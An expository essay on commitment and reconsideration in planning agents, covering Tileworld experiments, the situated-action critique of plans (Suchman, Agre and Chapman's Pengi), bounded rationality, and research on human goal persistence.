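Suppose an agent moves along a row of numbered squares, taking one clock tick per move. It starts at square 0 and plans a route to the only hole, at square 8. Planning takes either one tick or four, and each plan reflects the world as it was when planning began.

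In one version, the hole stays open. In the other, it disappears just as a bold agent reaches square 3, and a new hole opens at square −1. The table shows how many ticks each agent takes to reach an open hole.

| Agent | Planning takes 1: hole stays | Planning takes 1: hole disappears | Planning takes 4: hole stays | Planning takes 4: hole disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 9 | 19 | 12 | 25 |
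| Replans after four steps | 10 | 12 | 16 | 21 |
| Cautious | 16 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Bold, but replans if its target disappears | 9 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

When planning takes one tick, the bold agent reaches square 3 at tick 4. It then walks the remaining five squares even though the hole has disappeared, plans again, and walks nine squares back to the new hole, arriving at tick 19. The agent that watches its target starts planning again at tick 4, finishes at tick 5, and walks four squares to the new hole, arriving at tick 9.

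The cautious agent does nearly as well here, arriving at tick 10. But when the hole stays open, it spends seven extra ticks recomputing a route it already had. It would be faster on average than the ordinary bold agent only if holes disappeared like this in more than about 44% of cases.

Planning more often doesn't keep an agent up to date if each plan takes too long to make. When planning takes four ticks in this example, the cautious agent never beats the bold one. It takes 40 ticks if the hole stays. If the hole disappears, both agents arrive at tick 25, while the agent that replans after four steps arrives at tick 21. The cautious agent does poorly partly because the hole disappears while it is planning, so it finishes an out-of-date plan and takes a step in the wrong direction.

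The agent that watches its target is fastest, or ties for fastest, in every column. It makes a new plan only when the hole disappears, and it does so at once.

### Why new holes are different

Kinny and Georgeff also tried an agent that made a new plan whenever a new hole appeared. It did worse than an agent that ignored change altogether, except in fast-changing worlds.

A new hole gives the agent another option, but the old plan still works. Often the agent will think about the new hole and then continue to the old one. Suppose the hole at square 8 in the example stays open while three others open further away. An agent that stops to think about each one arrives at tick 12 instead of tick 9 when planning takes one tick, and at tick 24 instead of tick 12 when planning takes four. It never changes course, so the extra planning is wasted.

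In a slowly changing world, an agent that ignores change loses little, because its target is usually still there when it arrives. In a fast-changing world, the target has often gone, so anything that makes the agent replan may save it a pointless trip, even if the new hole that triggered the replanning is no use. This probably explains why reacting to every new hole stopped being worse than ignoring change in such worlds.

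The results fit Bratman's distinction between news that makes a plan impossible, like Ruth's cancelled flight, and news that merely counts against it. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, the agent that watches its target is single-minded, because it gives up an intention once it believes success is no longer possible.

The experiment shows only that reacting to every new opportunity isn't worthwhile when most of them are no better than what the agent is already doing. A hole worth ten times as much as the current target might still be worth stopping for, and a filter override exists to catch such cases.

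### A richer Tileworld

Three years after Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack and several colleagues repeated their test in a more complicated Tileworld. The agent now had to refuel at a gas station. It could carry several tiles at once, but then it used fuel faster. Tiles and holes had shapes, and the agent earned more points for filling a hole with tiles that matched. It could also earn points by stockpiling tiles at particular places. It therefore had to choose between different kinds of goal, and between better and worse ways of achieving each one.

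Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running each combination 51 times for a total of 7,854 trials. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its options before finishing its current plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it perceived.

More committed agents tended to be more effective, though the effect levelled off at high and low levels of commitment. The difference between the most and least committed agents was modest, at most about 0.11 on a normalised scale of effectiveness.

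The benefit of commitment depended on how fast the world changed. The table gives some of Pollack's results for the most and least committed agents. The *t* statistic compares the difference between their average scores with the variation between trials, so a high value means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Rate of change | *t* | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | No |
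| 3 | 3.13 | Yes |
| 10 | 5.73 | Yes |
| 20 | 7.00 | Yes |
| 40 | 3.16 | Yes |
| 50 | 2.26 | Yes |
| 60 | 0.71 | No |

The differences between the agents at the two ends of the table are not statistically significant. In the slowest world, scores varied greatly from trial to trial because the agent was sometimes lucky enough to complete every task. In the fastest world, both agents did so badly that their scores differed little.

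Pollack explains the rise and fall in the filter's benefit by the burden of thinking and the loss from missed opportunities, which both grow as the world speeds up. A filter helps little in a slow world, where few new options arise and the agent has time to consider them, but it helps more as options multiply and time runs short. But when the world changes so fast that an agent can complete only a small share of its tasks, each task it could have completed matters more, so discarding a good option does more harm.

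Within the range that Pollack tested, the second loss never outweighed the first, and the most committed agent stayed ahead on average. This may differ from Kinny and Georgeff's finding that cautious agents caught up in fast worlds because the two experiments varied different things. Kinny and Georgeff varied how many steps an agent took before planning again, while Pollack varied how strongly it filtered out new options. A filter doesn't by itself make an agent keep walking towards a hole that has disappeared, because the disappearance isn't a new option. Pollack's committed agents may therefore have avoided the mistake that hurt Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent most.

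### Watching the reasons for a plan

If an agent should replan when its target disappears, perhaps it should also replan when there is a change in anything else the plan relies on. Engineers have tried this in Soar, an architecture for artificial agents that divides a task into subtasks, which work much like intentions.

In older versions of Soar, as in PRS, the agent abandoned a subtask when any of a fixed set of conditions stopped holding. In PRS the programmer has to list these conditions in advance. If she leaves one out, the agent may carry on after the subtask has stopped making sense. If she includes one that rarely matters, the agent may keep abandoning and restarting the subtask unnecessarily.

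*An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* describes a newer method in which the agent tracks the facts it has used in reasoning within a subtask. If one of these facts changes, the agent drops the subtask without deliberating and works out a new one if it still needs to. This makes the agent more cautious than the older kind, but only about facts it has relied on.

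The designers tested both kinds of agent in a simulated air battle, with one agent flying the lead aircraft and another flying as its wing. With the new method, the lead used 39% less computing time and the wing 81% less. Much of the wing's improvement came from a separate change that let it remember commands it had already given, so this seems to be only limited evidence for caution in a fast-changing world. In a slower world of movable blocks, the more cautious agent formed more new intentions and performed about as well as before. These tests also measured computing time more than success, so they only weakly support Kinny and Georgeff's findings.

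The air battle also shows how an agent can monitor its situation too closely. When an enemy plane came within range, the older agent took 0.27 seconds on average to fire a missile, and the newer one took 0.95 seconds. The newer agent was slower partly because it split the task into smaller steps, and partly because it kept revising its preparations as the situation changed. During a hard turn, it might also replace a heading of 90.2 degrees with one of 90.1. The delay in firing let it aim more accurately, and no enemy planes escaped as a result, but some might have in a closer contest.

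Another approach is for the agent to consider a change before dropping its plan. In *rationale-based monitoring*, which Pollack helped to develop, a planner sets up a monitor for each relevant feature of the world as it makes its plan. When one of these features changes, the planner considers whether the change affects the plan and whether to repair it. This avoids abandoning a plan over a change of a tenth of a degree, but the planner has to spend time deciding that the change doesn't matter.

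### How far the results carry over

The agent that watches its target has a large advantage in Kinny and Georgeff's world, because it learns immediately that the target has gone, without spending any time on checking. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, call an environment *accessible* if the agent can observe its complete state. Few real environments are accessible. A delivery robot on the ground floor can't see whether the office on the third floor is still open, and may have to ring someone to find out. In the example with the row of squares, suppose that checking on the target after each step took one tick, as long as making a plan. If the hole stayed open, the agent that watches its target would take 16 ticks, the same as the cautious agent.

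Kinny and Georgeff's agents also had complete and correct plans. A route to a hole had no gaps to fill in later, so the experiment doesn't test commitment to the partial plans that Bratman described. Moving to the next square always worked, but an agent whose plans often contain mistakes has reason to reconsider them even in a world where nothing changes.

The tests may underestimate the value of commitment. These versions of Tileworld have only one agent, so nobody relies on it to be at a particular hole at a particular time, and filling one hole rarely depends on having filled another. When Ruth changes her flight, she may have to change her hotel and disappoint her friend, but an agent in Kinny and Georgeff's world that changes its target loses only the time it has spent planning and walking.

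Real tasks are also hard to place on these graphs. *Specification of a test environment and performance measures for perturbation-tolerant cognitive agents* argues that even Tileworld, perhaps the most popular and adjustable test of its kind, has few features that researchers can easily isolate and measure. A rate of change of 20 has a definite meaning in Pollack's simulation, but an office or an airport has no obvious equivalent. A designer who wants to know whether a delivery robot should be bold will probably have to test it in the building, or have it estimate when reconsidering its plan is worth the time.

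These experiments all evaluate commitment by the agent's score or computing time. They support Bratman's claim that an agent with limited time can do better by not reopening some questions. A utility maximizer could accept that claim as good advice about how to score well. The experiments can't show whether an agent should keep a plan when doing so lowers its score. They also don't test whether a plan controls what an agent does, because the programmers built these agents to carry out the next step of whatever plan they had adopted.

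## Do plans control behaviour at all?

Unlike Kinny and Georgeff's agents, people were not designed to carry out their plans. In the 1980s, several researchers argued that plans don't control what people do, and some added that artificial agents can often manage without plans. If these researchers were right, a theory of planning agents might describe how people talk about their actions better than it describes how they act.

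### A copier, a canoe and a map

The best-known of these arguments comes from *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman 1987). Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system. The system was designed on the assumption that what people do reflects an underlying plan, so that the machine and its user would understand each other if each could recognise the other's plan. Suchman found that the design relied on the machine's insensitivity to users' particular circumstances, and that this insensitivity was also its basic limitation. Suppose a user puts a page in the wrong way round and presses the start button. If the machine can detect only the button press, it will display the next instruction, and she will reasonably conclude that she has loaded the page correctly.

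This shows that instructions written in advance can't replace watching what the user does, but not that the users had no plans of their own. For her broader claim, Suchman relies on argument and a comparison of two ways of navigating at sea. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. A navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk starts with a destination and steers by the wind, waves and stars as he goes. He can point to the destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman thinks that everyone acts like the Trukese navigator, even if some people talk like the European one, because nobody can fully anticipate the circumstances of an action.

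Suchman thinks a plan is a resource for action and doesn't determine its course. She compares it to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will also be looking at the terrain. Another of her examples, which Buteau quotes in *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*, is a canoeist about to run some rapids. From the bank, he might decide to keep left, pass between two large rocks and then work back to the right. Once he is on the water, he must rely on whatever skill he has to respond to the current. The purpose of the plan is to put him in a good position to use that skill, not to get the canoe through the rapids.

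### Programs and directions

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, distinguish two views of plans. On the *plan-as-program* view, a clever planner writes a plan and a simple executor carries it out step by step, returning control to the planner if something goes wrong. On the *plan-as-communication* view, using a plan is like following directions, in that the agent has to work out what the plan means in its current situation.

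They raise four objections to treating plans as programs. Constructing such a plan can take an impractical amount of computation. The world may change while the agent is carrying it out. A simple executor needs more detail than any planner could supply. And someone or something has to connect the words or symbols in the plan with actual objects, which is often hard. For example, a traveller who plans to pick up her suitcase still has to tell which suitcase is hers.

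The second objection covers opportunities as well as plans that fail. When an agent goes to the kitchen for a pen, an executor may well detect an obstacle such as a closed kitchen door. An opportunity, such as a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen, is harder to detect because so many things might count as one.

To illustrate the alternative, Agre and Chapman gave three people who didn't know the area a single sentence of directions to a subway station about three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston, and all three found it. The directions told them to cross Essex Street, which had no sign near the crossing, and then go left up a hill, but didn't mention the fence they had to walk round to get there. They also had to realise that the entrance to a car park didn't count as the "first right".

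Agre and Chapman also watched videotapes of pairs of people playing arcade games. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn left at once. She might wait until she reached a doorway, or turn right first to kill a monster that would otherwise have shot her in the back. If she could only turn right, she might assume her partner had misspoken. Both players would still think she had followed the instruction.

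### A penguin without a plan

Agre and Chapman wanted to show that activity could look planned without any plan behind it. They wrote a program, Pengi, to play a video game called Pengo. The player controls a penguin, which has to avoid some bees and kill others by kicking ice cubes at them. The cubes slide in a straight line, so the penguin needs a cube that is in line with a bee.

In one situation they describe, no cube is in line with the bee. But if the penguin kicks a certain cube to the right, that cube will slide until it hits another and stop in line with the bee. A conventional planner would produce four steps: go to the left of the cube, kick it, go to the top of the cube, and kick it again. The executor would then have to keep checking that the bee hadn't wandered off and that no other bee had moved the cubes.

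Pengi may make the same four moves, but it never represents them as a sequence. At each moment it looks for patterns on the screen that suggest an action:

- If a cube next to the penguin is in line with a bee and nothing is in the way, it kicks the cube.
- If a cube in line with a bee is nearby, it moves the penguin towards that cube.
- If it finds the arrangement of two cubes just described, it moves the penguin to the cube it needs to kick first.

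Pengi makes the final kick because a cube is now in line with a bee, regardless of the earlier moves, whereas a plan executor would make it because it had reached step four.

Pengi does look ahead, since it chooses moves by their likely results. Agre and Chapman say that it plays "a pretty decent game" but does silly things in situations they haven't provided for. They also accept that many activities require plans, and that Pengi might need one if the game became harder.

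Rodney Brooks built robots on similar principles. Maes's *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* describes such a robot as a set of modules that each connect sensors to motors and handle one small task. The robot has less need of an internal model because, in Brooks's phrase, the "world is its own best model". In a related robot by Maja Matarić, one module steers towards a wall when the robot is too far away, and another steers away when it is too close. Together they make the robot follow the wall, although that is neither module's task. An observer could easily think the robot had a plan to follow the wall.

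### Is improvisation still symbol processing?

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) defend the older view of the mind as a system that manipulates symbols. They define a symbol as a pattern that designates something, such as an object or a movement, and that the system can compare with other patterns. A symbol system turns what it senses into symbols, stores and changes them, and uses them to produce actions. Vera and Simon argue that programs like Pengi are thoroughly symbolic by this definition.

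Vera and Simon may be right that Pengi is a symbol system, but this wouldn't show that plans control behaviour. They say that a symbol system can act without planning, when a symbol for what it senses directly triggers a symbol for a movement. Pengi could therefore be a symbol system without plans.

*Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (Suchman, 1993) was one of several replies from their critics. According to the editors of an anthology that reprints her preface, Suchman doesn't deny that plans exist or ask AI researchers to give them up. She argues that plans are products of situated action and resources for it, but don't control it. If that is her view, Vera and Simon's defence of symbols doesn't address her main claim.

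Agre (1993) also replied in *The Symbolic Worldview*. His earlier work with Chapman explains why the two sides saw Pengi so differently. A conventional program might use the symbols BEE-34 and BEE-35, each of which always refers to the same bee. Pengi instead keeps track of *the-bee-I-am-chasing*, which may be a different bee a moment later. Agre and Chapman describe this as a causal relationship between the agent and whatever currently plays a certain role in its activity. Vera and Simon can still call it a symbol, since it designates a bee, but their definition is then so broad that it does little to distinguish Pengi from a program that builds a model of the whole board.

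Clancey (1993), in a reply also called *Situated Action*, objects that processes in the brain are not the same kind of thing as the symbols people create and use. Ruth can consult a written plan, such as an itinerary, which is made of symbols, but it doesn't follow that her brain contains something similar and reads instructions from it.

### The cost of reacting to everything

An agent without plans needs another way to choose its actions. One possibility is a *universal plan*, which specifies a reaction to every situation the agent might meet and is called a policy in the theory of decision processes. Matthew Ginsberg argued that universal plans are almost always a bad idea. Chapman summarises his argument as saying that they are infeasible because their size grows exponentially. If a situation has 20 features, each present or absent, a full table needs about a million entries. With 50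 features, it needs about a quadrillion.

Ginsberg extended his criticism to Pengi, but it is less convincing there because Pengi doesn't list every arrangement of the board. A rule about *the-bee-I-am-chasing* covers any bee in any position, whereas a table with a separate symbol for each bee would need many entries to do the same. But this approach depends on the designers finding a few patterns that are enough for good play, and Pengi makes silly moves when they miss some. Ginsberg's argument is therefore strong against complete tables but weaker against reactive agents in general.

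Another way to limit the work is to let the agent ignore some of its options. Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* tests this in a simulated world that Toby Tyrrell designed. A small animal has to find food and water, escape predators, avoid other hazards, groom itself, sleep at home and mate. It misperceives most things that aren't right next to it. Its score is the number of times it mates in its lifetime.

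Tyrrell's own control system considers every goal at every moment, and it can choose an action that partly serves several goals. Bryson's system, Edmund, ranks its goals by priority. It attends to the most urgent one and ignores considerations relevant only to the others. After each basic action it checks its main goals again, so a predator can interrupt mating.

| World | Edmund, normal food | Tyrrell's system, normal food | Edmund, scarce food | Tyrrell's system, scarce food |
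|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered visibility | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Poorer navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered movement and energy use | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund did better in three of the four worlds, and by a much larger margin when food was scarce. Tyrrell's system did better in the fourth, where activities such as running and mating used much less energy. With normal food, the difference across all four worlds combined was not statistically significant. Edmund was also far simpler, with 26 thresholds compared to 264 weights in Tyrrell's system.

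Some of Edmund's advantage over Tyrrell's system may come from tuning. Bryson tried random values for six of Edmund's thresholds in 4,400 trials and kept the best set, which raised its average score by 25%, but she ran Tyrrell's system unchanged. Still, the results count against the idea that an agent in a dangerous, changing world has to attend to everything all the time. They support filtering more than planning, because Bryson wrote Edmund's priorities in advance and Edmund never adopts a plan of its own.

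### What is left of the critique

Bratman holds that plans are partial, so he can accept much of what Suchman says. Ruth's intention to take a taxi at six doesn't specify how to get through a crowded hotel lobby. The Trukese navigator is hardly a counterexample. The anthropologist Thomas Gladwin, whose account Suchman uses, wrote that the navigator sails without any planning, unless the intention to reach a particular island counts as a plan. For Bratman it counts, since it settles where the navigator is going and leaves him to work out how to get there.

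The objections about computation and detail also mostly don't apply to Bratman, who recommends partial plans for much the same reasons. The objection about a changing world applies only partly, because his agents can reconsider and a filter override can let an opportunity through. But the override must be quick, and Agre and Chapman are right that no short list of tests will cover every possible opportunity.

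Their point about interpretation is harder to answer. The player who has agreed to turn left needs to turn right and kill the monster to carry out the instruction safely. A quick filter that checks only for overlaps in time and place would probably block the right turn. To allow it, the filter would have to take account of the plan's purpose, and the check might no longer be quick. An agent therefore needs judgement both to carry out its plan and to tell what the plan rules out.

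Agre and Chapman also disagree with Bratman about how much a plan constrains an agent. Agre and Chapman say an agent continually redecides what to do and uses its plan "on an equal basis with other resources". Bratman thinks an intention settles some questions, so the agent doesn't keep redeciding them. The canoeist seems to do both. Every stroke is a fresh response to the water, but he needn't keep asking whether the right-hand channel would have been better.

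The most serious challenge is that a plan may be only a story about behaviour. Suchman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a supposed counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but the students found sensible advice in them. When two answers conflicted, they decided that the counsellor had learned more and changed his mind, or had some deeper purpose. So people can find a plan where there is none. They may do the same with their own past actions, and Suchman notes that people often recognise something as their goal only after they have come across it.

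Orderly behaviour, or a convincing account of it afterwards, is therefore weak evidence of a plan. Pengi makes its four orderly moves without one. But Garfinkel's experiment concerns how people interpret answers they have already received, and Ruth forms her intention on Monday, before she flies on Friday. To find out whether a plan made a difference, we have to ask what the agent would have done in the same circumstances with a different plan.

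Suppose two channels through the rapids are equally good and the canoeist picks the left one. If he would have gone down the right one had he picked it, his plan explains which channel he took, even though it explains none of his strokes. Pengi makes no earlier decision that could have this kind of effect. When it is in front of a cube that is in line with the bee it is chasing, it will kick the cube regardless of how it got there.

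By this test, people's plans often control what they do, at least in outline. Ruth and her friend could hardly keep meeting at the right place and time if their arrangements had no effect on where they went. Suchman could agree and still say, correctly, that this leaves most of the action unexplained. In a BDI program, the designer can easily establish a plan's effect by reading the code that selects the next step. If an agent writes out a plan and then chooses each action by some other process, the written plan is very little evidence of what controls its actions until someone changes the plan and sees whether the agent acts differently.

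## Is commitment only maximization with limited time to think?

Kinny and Georgeff's agents did better by keeping their plans partly because planning took time. This could support a reductive view, on which a planning agent is just a utility maximizer whose thinking uses time or other resources. For such an agent, reconsidering a plan is one more action with benefits and drawbacks, and it will reconsider only when the benefits are greater.

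The idea is older than BDI agents. In the 1960s I. J. Good distinguished "type I" rationality, which maximizes expected utility but ignores the time and effort of deliberation, from "type II", which takes them into account. Schut and Wooldridge trace the idea from Good to a rule that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published in 1991.

### The price of thinking

Russell and Wefald's agent always has a default action, which it will take if it stops thinking now. Further thinking is useful only because it might replace the default action with a better one.

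```
net value of thinking = expected improvement in the action
                        − cost of the time it takes
```

The agent does whichever piece of thinking has the highest expected net value, and repeats this until none has a positive value. Then it carries out the default.

Suppose a chief executive is about to cut spending, but could first run a week-long simulation to check whether closing factories would be better. The delay loses 2 units of value, and she gains 20 if the simulation changes her mind. At a 5% chance of that, the expected gain is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so she should go ahead with the cuts. At a 20% chance, the expected gain is 4, so she should run the simulation. She breaks even at 10%, where the expected gain equals the loss from the delay.

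At 20%, she should run the simulation even though it will probably change nothing. *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) uses a stricter standard, like Payne's, on which an agent should deliberate only when this will change its intentions. Its simulated robot, Milou, has to fetch potato crisps from rooms A and B. Milou finds the main door to A closed, and the only other way in is through a cluttered corridor, so it deliberates and goes to B first. When it comes back, the door is still closed. It deliberates again, but has no alternative left and takes the corridor. The second deliberation was a mistake by the stricter standard, but it may have been right by Russell and Wefald's rule if there was a fair chance of finding something better.

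Applying the rule also takes thought, because the agent has to estimate the value of thinking. It could ask whether that estimate is worth making, and so on, which leads to what Parsons and colleagues call a "tower of meta-controllers". Russell and Wefald avoid the tower by having the agent consider one piece of thinking at a time, as if it had to act immediately afterwards. But if a rough simulation would never change the executive's mind by itself but would show her which detailed simulation to run, this shortcut assigns the rough one no value and she never starts. At some point the agent has to follow a rule without checking whether following it is worthwhile.

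### An agent that sets its own commitment

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, built the rule into the `reconsider` step of a BDI agent. The default action is the next step of the current plan, and the only kind of thinking is to deliberate about which intention to have. They tested the agent in Kinny and Georgeff's simplified Tileworld, where it always chooses the nearest hole. It compares two quantities:

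- the distance to the hole it is heading for;
- its average distance from all the squares on the grid, divided by the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated.

The agent carries on if the first quantity is smaller than the second, and otherwise it deliberates. Suppose its hole is 4 squares away and the average distance is 10. If two new holes have probably appeared, the second quantity is 10/2 = 5, so the agent carries on. If four have, the second quantity is 10/4 = 2.5, so it stops to deliberate.

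Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold one and a cautious one. They varied the rate of change from 1 to 80 and the planning time from 0 to 4 steps, and ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was the most effective at every rate of change. Its lead over the bold agent shrank as planning became slower, and at the longest planning time the two were about equally effective, although the adaptive agent made far fewer moves. The cautious agent lost the most effectiveness when planning was slow.

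An agent that sets its own level of commitment therefore seems to do at least as well as one with a fixed level. But the experiment supports the reductive view less than it appears to. Schut and Wooldridge's general theory subtracts a penalty for time used, but the comparison they used in Tileworld has no term for how long planning takes. The adaptive agent also became *less* committed as planning became slower, whereas a larger penalty for thinking should, other things equal, make an agent think less often. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more happens when planning takes longer, so the agent does better to replan sooner. That may be true, but the reductive view explains commitment by a different effect.

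Another result is harder for the reductive view to explain. Even when planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one until the rate of change reached about 28, so its advantage can't have come from saving time on planning. If each round of thinking led to a better choice, extra thinking that took no time could do no harm. But these agents consider only which hole is nearest. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that a cautious agent turns back for a new hole that is slightly nearer and loses the older one, which will probably disappear first.

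Cariani discusses the same two quantities as they appear in a paper by Schut, Wooldridge and Simon Parsons. He doubts that they are good estimates of value, since they ignore how many points each hole is worth and how close the new holes are. He also doubts that comparing the quantities is reasoning about reasoning, because the agent is only running a simple test on its surroundings. Anything that starts or stops deliberation is metareasoning in a loose sense, but calling it that explains very little.

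Cariani seems right about this agent. A defender of the reductive view could reply that the designer did the maximizing and the agent only needs the result. Russell later defended an ideal of this kind, *bounded optimality*, on which the best agent behaves as well as possible given its computing resources. Such an agent need not calculate the value of thinking, and may just have a habit of leaving settled questions closed. This version of the reductive view is more plausible, but it is close to Bratman's own two-tier consequentialism. It explains why intentions are useful to a limited agent without eliminating them.

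### Translating plans into policies

A translation between BDI agents and Markov decision processes might also support the reductive view. The solution to a Markov decision process is a policy in the technical sense, and the optimal policy maximizes expected total reward, with later rewards slightly discounted. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons compared the two approaches experimentally and proposed to work out a formal correspondence between them.

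Such a correspondence converts plans into policies and policies into plans. Suppose the delivery robot plans to go to the ramp, climb it and hand over the parcel. This plan gives it an action in each of three states, and if we add some action for every other state, we have a policy. To get a plan from a policy, we start from the robot's current state, take the action that the policy gives, move to the most likely next state, and repeat until the robot earns its reward. The plan is the list of actions taken along the way.

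To represent commitment in a policy, we also have to count a robot's current intention as part of its state. Halfway between the lift and the ramp, a robot that has decided on the ramp goes one way and a robot that has decided on the lift goes the other. A policy can't give both actions for the same state, but it can cover both robots if their different intentions put them in different states. It can also specify when they reconsider.

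This proves that a policy can represent everything a planning agent does, provided that the states include its intentions, but not that the agent maximizes anything. A robot that drives in circles also follows a policy. We could invent a reward for driving in circles, but we could do the same for any behaviour, so the reward wouldn't explain why the robot does it.

The translation also doesn't give an agent a practical way to find the best policy. In the simplified Tileworld, the agent can be on any square and each square may or may not contain a hole, so a grid with *n* squares on each side has *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states. A 4 × 4 grid has about a million states and a 7 × 7 grid about 10^16. Simari and Parsons put the limit for an exact solution at about 4 × 4 or 5 × 5.

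For larger grids, Simari and Parsons used approximate solutions. On a 7 × 7 grid, an agent that considered only the three nearest holes beat the BDI agent, even when planning took the BDI agent no time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did far better than the approximations when the world changed slowly, and never did worse. Simari and Parsons describe this work as preliminary, and better approximations might have beaten the BDI agent there too. Still, the results fit the reductive view's prediction that planning is a good substitute for the optimal policy when the agent can't get close to computing it.

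### Is there a best plan to find?

The philosopher John Pollock (not Martha Pollack, who co-created Tileworld) questions the underlying assumption that there is a best plan, which an agent would find if it had enough time. *Against Optimality* first argues that agents have to choose plans and not single actions. Suppose an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a truck built to carry one ton. The best single trip may be to take both at once and risk damaging the springs. If there is time for two trips, it is better to move the gold and silver separately, but neither of these trips is better by itself than the overloaded one.

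Plans, however, can't simply be ranked by expected value. Pollock imagines an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Suppose delivering to office 1 is worth 5 and delivering to office 2 is worth 4, so the first plan seems better. But if recharging the battery is worth 3, delivering to office 2 and recharging is worth 7, which beats delivering to office 1 alone. Delivering to office 1 and recharging is worth 8, which beats that, and the robot can go on adding unrelated errands. If it should adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher value, it should almost never adopt one.

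It could avoid this by comparing only universal plans, which cover every situation and so leave nothing to add. But Pollock, like Ginsberg, thinks such plans are far too large for a real agent to construct, and people manage without them. Pollock describes a table with 300 blocks, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Each block removed earns $100 and each push costs $2. About half the blocks are greasy, and the arm removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. The player has 300 chances to push and can pay $1 between pushes to look at the table. Everyone Pollock asked quickly saw that the best plan is to push each button once and never look. Yet a universal plan for this problem would have to cover more than 10^744 states of knowledge.

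Pollock's alternative is *locally global planning*. The agent merges all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a *master plan*. It judges a new plan by how much that plan would add to the master plan's value (Pollock 2000, *Locally Global Planning*). Recharging might be worth 3 by itself, but it adds much less if the robot already plans to replace its battery soon. The master plan covers only the situations that the agent's plans mention, so it is far smaller than a universal plan.

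This is a good objection to treating planning as an imperfect search for the best plan, but it does less to defend commitment. Given two master plans, Pollock's agent should choose the one with the higher expected value, giving no extra weight to the older one. If the robot notices that going to office 2 would make its master plan slightly more valuable, it should switch. Pollock's agent still maximizes, though only over the plans it has thought of so far, and it keeps its current plan largely because thinking of others takes time.

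### People who don't switch

People sometimes keep a goal when comparing it with the alternative would take hardly any thought. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked participants to steer a figure across a map to either of two equally desirable restaurants in as few steps as possible. They compared the participants with an optimal policy, which takes both restaurants into account at every step. The instructions didn't mention intention or commitment, and committing to one restaurant could worsen a participant's performance.

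Across four experiments, the participants showed three kinds of behaviour that the optimal policy did not:

- *Goal perseverance*: when an unexpected drift made the other restaurant the better target, they kept heading for the original one.
- *Self-binding*: they avoided a path that kept several futures open and took one that committed them.
- *Temporal leap*: they committed themselves to a later destination before reaching the nearer one.

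The effort of thinking on the spot doesn't seem to explain the first of these, because participants can see at a glance which restaurant is closer. But they may have been following a habit that helps in situations where reconsidering is harder. Cheng and colleagues suggest that one function of intention is to reduce computation. Caltech's *What Makes Us Persist Toward Long-Term Goals?* gives this some support. It quotes a researcher who says that judging a goal by its momentum, meaning progress so far and the rate of progress, works nearly as well as looking ahead and takes much less computation.

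Cheng and colleagues suggest that commitment also serves to make a person's actions easier for an observer to predict. *People Expect Others to Plan with Consistency to Intention* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which people expected others to stay consistent with their intentions when desires conflicted. *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the presence of other people alters how strongly people commit themselves, to what, and when. This is hard to explain if commitment only saves thought, although company might also make thinking harder. In *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues propose that even when people are alone, they commit themselves as if before an audience, because they have internalized the gaze of a partner.

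*The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, a psychology review by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, lists three benefits of sticking to goals: it saves thought, shields decisions from interference, and keeps up motivation when rewards are far off. A machine that doesn't get distracted or discouraged wouldn't need the last two. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could vary how hard it is to compare the restaurants while keeping everything else the same. If people were just as persistent when the comparison was effortless, the effort of comparing couldn't explain their persistence on that occasion, though a general habit still might.

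### When thinking gets cheap

If agents commit to plans only because thinking takes time, commitment should weaken as computing gets faster. In the executive's case, a change of plan is worth 20, so under Russell and Wefald's rule, reconsidering is worthwhile only if the chance of a change exceeds the utility lost by thinking, divided by 20. Faster computing reduces that loss, which lowers the threshold for reconsidering.

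| Cost of thinking | Reconsider if the chance of a change is |
|---|---|
| 2 | above 10% |
| 0.2 | above 1% |
| 0 | above zero |

If stopping to think has a cost of 2, she ignores a 5% chance that she would change her mind. If the cost is 0.2, she should stop and think. She won't necessarily change her plans much more often, since most of this thinking will confirm them, but as the cost falls, having already decided does less to keep her from reconsidering.

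Deliberation may always take some time or effort. Cariani denies that computing power is effectively unlimited for most ordinary planning, and gives the examples of deciding when to change the subject of a conversation and how to finish a half-written script. Such cases have no short list of options, so a faster agent can always find more to consider. Finding things out also takes time or effort that computing power doesn't remove. And an agent that deliberates badly, as the cautious agent in Tileworld perhaps did, can do worse by deliberating often, even if deliberation takes no time or effort.

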